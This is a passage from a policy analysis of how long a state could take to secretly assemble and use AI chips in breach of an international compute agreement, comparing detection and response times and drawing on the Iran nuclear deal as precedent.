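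| Diplomacy | Days | Weeks to many years |
| Sanctions | Days to months | Years, if ever |
| Sabotage | Weeks if agents already have access, otherwise months or years | Immediately, but perhaps only for a while |
| Military attack | Days to weeks with a plan and forces ready | Hours to days |

**Diplomacy and sanctions** have been slow. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002, the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits in 2015. The council acted much faster against North Korea, adopting sanctions five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. A state with a hidden stock of chips would be even less vulnerable to a trade embargo in the short run, because it would already own the hardest part to replace. An embargo might delay it if it still needed transformers or optical parts.

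Sabotage can be precise. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly developed. But such an attack requires access to the target's systems and detailed knowledge of its equipment. A state that has just discovered a cluster may have neither, and a cluster with no internet connection is harder to reach, so cutting off its electricity would be simpler.

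Governments can attack within days of deciding to, but they may take years to decide, so the time measured for **military action** depends heavily on the start date. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began its own airstrikes. Counted from 2002, that response took 23 years. UN inspectors began work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the bombing campaign over Iraq's refusal to cooperate came in 1998.

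Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips and large nuclear arsenals, so an attack on a cluster in either country could start a far more dangerous war. That risk would make other governments slower to use force and more willing to accept doubtful explanations.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want the threat of sabotage to deter violations. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would disable the project through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They argue that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the major powers already face this threat.

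A hidden cluster weakens this kind of deterrence because rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't found. A state that expected to finish before anyone noticed would have less reason to fear sabotage. The threat is more convincing if the cluster needs a large construction site or a long training run. It also works better against declared chips. Scher and colleagues want these in monitored sites, partly because they would be easier to disable there.

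### Three cases

Each case below adds the training time at 40 percent utilization to the middle of the range of assembly times. The detection and response times are assumptions. The 90-day response allows two weeks for an inspection, about six weeks for diplomacy, and a month to prepare and carry out sabotage or an attack. All times are in days.

| Cluster and starting point | Training run | Breakout | Detection | Response | Warning margin |
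|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, site ready | 10²⁴ FLOP | 35 | 120 | 90 | −175 |
| 10,000, site ready | 10²⁶ FLOP | 325 | 120 | 90 | +115 |
| 100,000, power missing | 10²⁶ FLOP | 210 | 90 | 90 | +30 |
| 500,000, nothing ready | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,060 | 365 | 90 | +605 |

**Assembling 10,000 chips at a prepared site** changes very little on the outside, so detection might depend on an informant or a glimpse of the racks in transit. The violator would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks, and even detection on the first day would leave a margin of minus 55 days. Other states would therefore need evidence at least 55 days before assembly began, which means finding the warehouse or the empty hall. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP adds 290 days of training, enough to make the margin positive.

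**100,000 chips without power.** Generators and cooling equipment would arrive early and be hard to hide, so other states might have good evidence within three months, leaving 120 days to stop the project. An attack or a quick diplomatic settlement would fit into that time, but sanctions that took a year to work would leave a margin of minus 245 days. The outcome depends mainly on response time, but assembly time also matters. If assembly took four months instead of six, the margin would be minus 30 days even with the 90-day response.

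**500,000 chips with no site.** Construction takes so long that other states could make several mistakes and still stop the cluster in time, unless they spent years arguing about their response. An inspector would at first find only an ordinary building site, but even if the evidence came only when the first racks arrived, around day 810 on a schedule like Abilene's, the margin would still be 160 days.

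The violator could shorten this margin by training in the first building while workers built the others. At Abilene's pace, 127,000 H100-equivalents would be ready after 16 months and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in another 23 days. With the same detection and response times, the margin would fall to about 55 days.

### The dispute over whether the warning is long enough

Optimists about detection argue that a violator that starts without power has to bring in racks, generators and cooling equipment, employ hundreds of people, and keep all of it secret for months, while other states need to find it only once. Scher and colleagues are also optimistic, provided governments are willing to enforce the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, tracking down existing chips is only slightly harder than controlling new ones.

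The main objection is that a careful violator would do most of this work in advance. If the hall, power and network for 100,000 chips are ready, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes two and a half to five months from start to finish. With the detection and response times from the second case, the margin drops from plus 30 days to between minus 30 and minus 105 days, which means the run would finish before it could be stopped. Detection would probably also take longer, since there would be no generator deliveries to notice.

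Optimists can reply that preparation also leaves evidence. A hall with 100 megawatts of cooling and no declared chips is an obvious place to inspect, and agencies could be watching it years before anyone moves a rack. If they find the chips in storage, before assembly begins, they have the whole breakout time to respond. This argument is good where such halls are rare, but weaker in China, where many data centers are underused and a spare hall could have an innocent explanation.

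The two sides also disagree about how clear the evidence would be. Even after years of smuggling investigations, Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China is more than five times its low one. Pessimists expect governments to face the same uncertainty about a hidden cluster, and expect the rival to deny everything. Optimists reply that smugglers never had to let inspectors in, whereas a treaty could make having undeclared chips a violation and treat a refusal to open a site as an admission of guilt. Under the MIRI draft, however, the accused state might sit on the council that approves inspections, so it could block one without formally refusing it.

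Politics is the hardest part to predict. Pessimists expect governments to take months or years to act, as they did with Iran and Iraq. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence to be willing to act, with limited military force if necessary. That is plausible, since states probably wouldn't sign such a restrictive agreement unless they were already frightened. But attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous, and leaders may change during a treaty that lasts decades.

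A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that China might gain by joining the agreement and cheating even if its covert project had little chance of success, because the agreement would slow the United States. If so, a low chance of success wouldn't be enough to deter a violation. Exposure could still hurt China, since the United States could then leave the agreement and resume its own program with far more chips than the hidden project had. But this risk deters China only if it expects other states to find the project and act on what they find.

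## Rules that would lengthen assembly

The terms of an agreement can affect how long a violation takes. A state whose declared chips are in a working cluster can expel the inspectors and start training within days. The state needs months if those chips are in sealed crates, their switches are in another city, and the nearest suitable hall has no cooling.

### What the MIRI draft covers

The MIRI draft defines AI hardware as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking, power and cooling equipment. Only a few of its rules use that definition. If inspectors can't verify what a site's hardware is doing, the owner must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. After a violation, the Executive Council can require a state to give up AI hardware, and other states may disable or destroy it as a last resort.

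The rules that might slow assembly mostly apply to chips alone. A state needs approval to move or destroy chips, but it can buy, move and stockpile switches, optical parts and pumps without approval. The register of declared clusters must list the interconnects that go with the chips, so inspectors would know about network equipment in use but not about spares in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to monitor factories that make AI chips "and relevant hardware," a phrase they leave to an annex to define. Negotiators could include switches or coolant distribution units in that definition.

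### How much delay each rule might add

These rough estimates are for a state that wants to use 100,000 declared H100-equivalents for forbidden training. They follow from the assembly times for a cluster of that size.

| Rule | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips in sealed storage instead of a working cluster | 1½–4 months | Stored chips can't do permitted work |
| Also put switches and cables out of the owner's reach | 1–2 months more | Ordinary data centers use the same parts |
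| Also strip power and cooling from empty halls | 2½–4 months more | Other buildings may have enough of both |
| Require notice before chips move | None | A violator can ignore it |
| Destroy surplus chips | Years, if inspectors watch the chip factories | Hidden chips survive |

The delays for networks and power would largely overlap.

Sealed storage also speeds up detection. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a ready site, the warning margin was between minus 105 and minus 30 days when detection took 90 days. If a broken seal alerted other states within 3 days, the margin would be between minus 18 and plus 57 days. But stored chips can't run existing AI services, which the MIRI draft is meant to preserve, so storage makes most sense for chips that nobody currently needs.

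The draft lets the treaty's technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips in use. Owners could then run finished models over slow cables, but a violator would have to reinstall a fast network before it could train normally, which would take weeks even if it already had all the parts. A violator could save some of that time by training on a lower-bandwidth network, as DeepSeek did. Each GB300 rack would still work as a 72-chip machine unless inspectors removed its nine switch trays, but removing them would make the rack much worse at running large models.

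Limits on stocks of optical parts would be hard to enforce, because a cluster of this size needs only a tiny share of the transceivers shipped each year. Cooling equipment is easier to check because it is bulky and stays in one place. An agreement could forbid any site from having much more power and cooling capacity than its declared equipment needs, and require owners to dismantle the power and cooling systems in any hall whose chips are removed. This would deny a violator a ready-made hall, which shortens assembly more than anything else. The rule would work better against liquid-cooled racks than against H100 servers, which can run in an ordinary cloud data center.

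Requiring advance notice of transfers makes any unannounced move suspicious, but the draft allows a state to make emergency moves for safety or security and report them afterwards. A violator could use this exception to explain a convoy that inspectors happened to see.

Destruction is the only one of these measures that a violator can't reverse. The draft bans salvaging components without permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. Chinese workshops already repair H100s, so a stock of "broken" chips could otherwise become a reserve. A destruction certificate covers only the chips listed on it, so a state could still hand in its worst chips and keep its best ones hidden and undeclared.

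### Iran's stored centrifuges

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines connected by pipes into groups called cascades. Breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that Iran's breakout time was about two months before the deal. The deal was designed to keep it at 12 months or more for over a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*.

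Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, according to Senator Manchin's office's *Overview of the Iran Deal*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says more than 13,000 machines were removed and placed under continuous monitoring. About 2,000 of them came from Fordow, an underground plant built to withstand most airstrikes, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

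The deal also covered the equipment around the centrifuges. EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the deal as published by the EU's diplomatic service, lists pipework, valves and the inverters that control the motors. At Fordow, Iran also had to remove electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and, in one wing, the blocks that held the machines in place. All of this went to a hall at the Natanz enrichment plant, where inspectors could monitor it for 15 years. Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a failed one of the same type, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. An agreement on chips could treat spare accelerators the same way, which would let owners maintain their clusters without access to a large reserve.

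Experts disagreed about how much time this gained. Albright told the US Senate that negotiators had considered leaving the centrifuges in place and only disconnecting their pipes, but dropped the idea because Iran could have reversed it too quickly. He preferred storage but still worried that Iran could reinstall about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m centrifuges within several months and reduce breakout time to well below a year. The Tower quotes him as saying that Iran should ideally destroy the excess machines. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, agreed.

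Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends storing Iran's centrifuges rather than destroying them. Technicians have to install, balance and spin up each centrifuge, and rushing tends to break the machines. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in one year and 6,000 in the next, so installing 13,000 would take more than two years at that pace. Inspectors would notice almost immediately. Destroying the centrifuges might backfire, because Iran would demand factories to make replacements, and legitimate production would make secret production harder to spot.

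Brookings and Albright were closer on speed than they seemed. At 6,000 machines a year, Iran could install 1,000 in two months, even faster than Albright feared. They differed mainly on which machines mattered, with Brookings counting thousands of old IR-1s and Albright concerned about a smaller number of better ones. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed a return to the deal, later made the same point that Iran could restore a given capacity faster with advanced centrifuges because it needed fewer of them. The same is true of chips, since modern racks provide the same capacity in far fewer units than older servers.

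Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, claimed that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Policy Briefs*. With the old machines, that would mean installing about 290 a day, roughly 18 times the rate in Iran's best year. Salehi had an obvious interest in making the threat sound credible, but advanced machines would have made the 45-day timeline less far-fetched.

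JINSA's 2022 estimate for a revived Iran nuclear deal allowed only 3 of about 26 weeks for taking equipment out of storage and reinstalling it, and enrichment took up most of the rest. If the training cap is low, a violator with chips has no step as slow as enrichment, because a large cluster can exceed the cap within hours. Storage alone would therefore give much less than the year of warning that negotiators wanted in Iran's case.

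The deal slowed Iran down for a time. JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* describes a three-year lull, followed by rapid installation of newer machines. This is evidence that monitored storage can last as long as the political agreement behind it, but it doesn't show how fast Iran could have reinstalled everything in an emergency. States also get faster at installation with experience. *Coming Up Short*, an online analysis that accounts for Iran's installation rate in 2025, calculates that even a deal removing every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would leave a breakout time of only 6 to 7 months, provided Iran had machines ready to install.

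Nuclear warheads are a simpler example of separation. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, and India is thought to have done the same. Crews have to join the two before a launch, which other countries may be able to see. But this step adds only hours or days, and no inspector verifies that the warheads are kept apart. Newer missiles in sealed canisters may already have their warheads attached. Rack-scale systems create a similar problem for chip agreements, because accelerators and the switches between them arrive in one cabinet.

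### Plan A's data centers near the rival

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make withdrawal harder without putting chips in storage. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or require chips to have licenses that other parties could refuse to renew. They could also put important data centers in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them. The draft itself requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must surrender its large clusters or permanently disable them.

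The AI Futures Project develops the third-country idea in Plan A. The group is concerned that if the deal ends, all of the enormous legal computing capacity could suddenly go into a race. One team member thinks the deal is more likely to break down or degrade in its first ten years than to face a covert project that overtakes it or threatens to (about 20 percent).

Under the plan, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy the chips before leaving so that China couldn't take them. China would do the same in Canada. The team thinks more distant sites would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to keep its own sites, or neither might bother to destroy anything.

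Each country would then fall back on an agreed "cold storage" reserve, much smaller than the destroyed capacity and roughly proportional to its capacity before the deal. The reserves could also contain safer models and many chips built to run only those models.

Under this arrangement, any race starts from stored reserves instead of running data centers, so it is slower and cannot begin immediately. The delay depends on how the reserves are stored. Complete racks beside a powered hall might be ready to train within two months, while chips without a site could take more than a year.

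Demolition would also make hidden chips more valuable. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is negligible compared with the scenario's legal capacity in 2034. If the data centers were demolished and the rival had a reserve of 50 million H100-equivalents (a made-up figure), the hidden stock would equal 3 percent of that reserve, and the hidden chips could already be running. The plan also relies on each government to destroy an extremely expensive asset during a crisis, perhaps within hours and on uncertain information. A government that hesitated could lose its chips to the rival.

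### Objections to slowing assembly

Most of the equipment is ordinary civilian hardware, such as the switches, transformers and chillers that hospitals, banks and phone companies use, and no inspectorate could track it all. The Iran nuclear deal addressed a similar problem with a procurement channel, in which other countries reviewed sensitive exports to Iran. But Albright's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015) warned that many governments would need more than the 30 days allowed to reject a sale. Such a channel would do little about China, which makes most of these parts itself. Rules would be more practical if they covered only the total power and cooling at large sites and equipment used mostly for AI, such as the switch trays of rack-scale systems.

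The rules would also affect declared stocks far more than hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that inspectors can still control monitored facilities as the computing power needed for a violation falls, partly because they can shut down a whole site from one point. Searches for hidden capacity stop working sooner. American intelligence agencies similarly thought Iran more likely to build a bomb in secret facilities than in declared ones. Albright judged that Iran could clear out a hidden plant with up to a few hundred centrifuges within the 24 days it had to admit inspectors, but not one with thousands.

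Declared chips would be the vast majority, and without rules for them a violator wouldn't need to hide anything. Limits on empty data center halls would also affect a hidden project, which needs somewhere to put its racks. These rules have to take effect early, because a state that has already hidden chips has probably also thought about the network switches it would need to connect them.

Storing chips can help a cheater by slowing the other side's response. In Gan's model, the leader answers a violation by restarting its own program. Suppose the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up, and the leader needs 6 months to detect the violation and 1 month to restart. The leader responds in time, after 7 months, but if it must first spend 3 months reassembling stored chips, it responds after 10 months, which is too late. Leaving some monitored clusters in working order would solve this, but those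 clusters could also be used for a quick breakout.

In a crisis, each side might start reassembling because it feared the other already had. A state might also take hardware out of storage only to gain leverage. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) describes reinstalling stored centrifuges as one of the most likely ways for Iran to pressure other governments. Such a bluff would look to a rival much like the start of a real breakout.

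Longer assembly doesn't by itself remove the advantage of going first. If both sides need 100 days and the second starts as soon as it notices the first, the first side's lead equals the detection delay. If seals and cameras reveal the assembly within a day, the lead is one day, and the two governments have about 99 days to talk before either has a complete cluster. If detection takes two months, the lead is two months and waiting is much riskier.

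The same rules might also delay the two countries by different amounts. China has more spare electricity and makes more of its own power equipment, so it could probably refit an empty hall faster than the United States could. If one country needed 60 days and the other 120, the slower one would have a strong reason to start early whenever relations worsened. Negotiators would therefore have to compare how quickly each side could use its reserve, as well as how many chips each reserve contained. They could perhaps test the speed by having both sides reassemble a small part of their reserves while inspectors watched.
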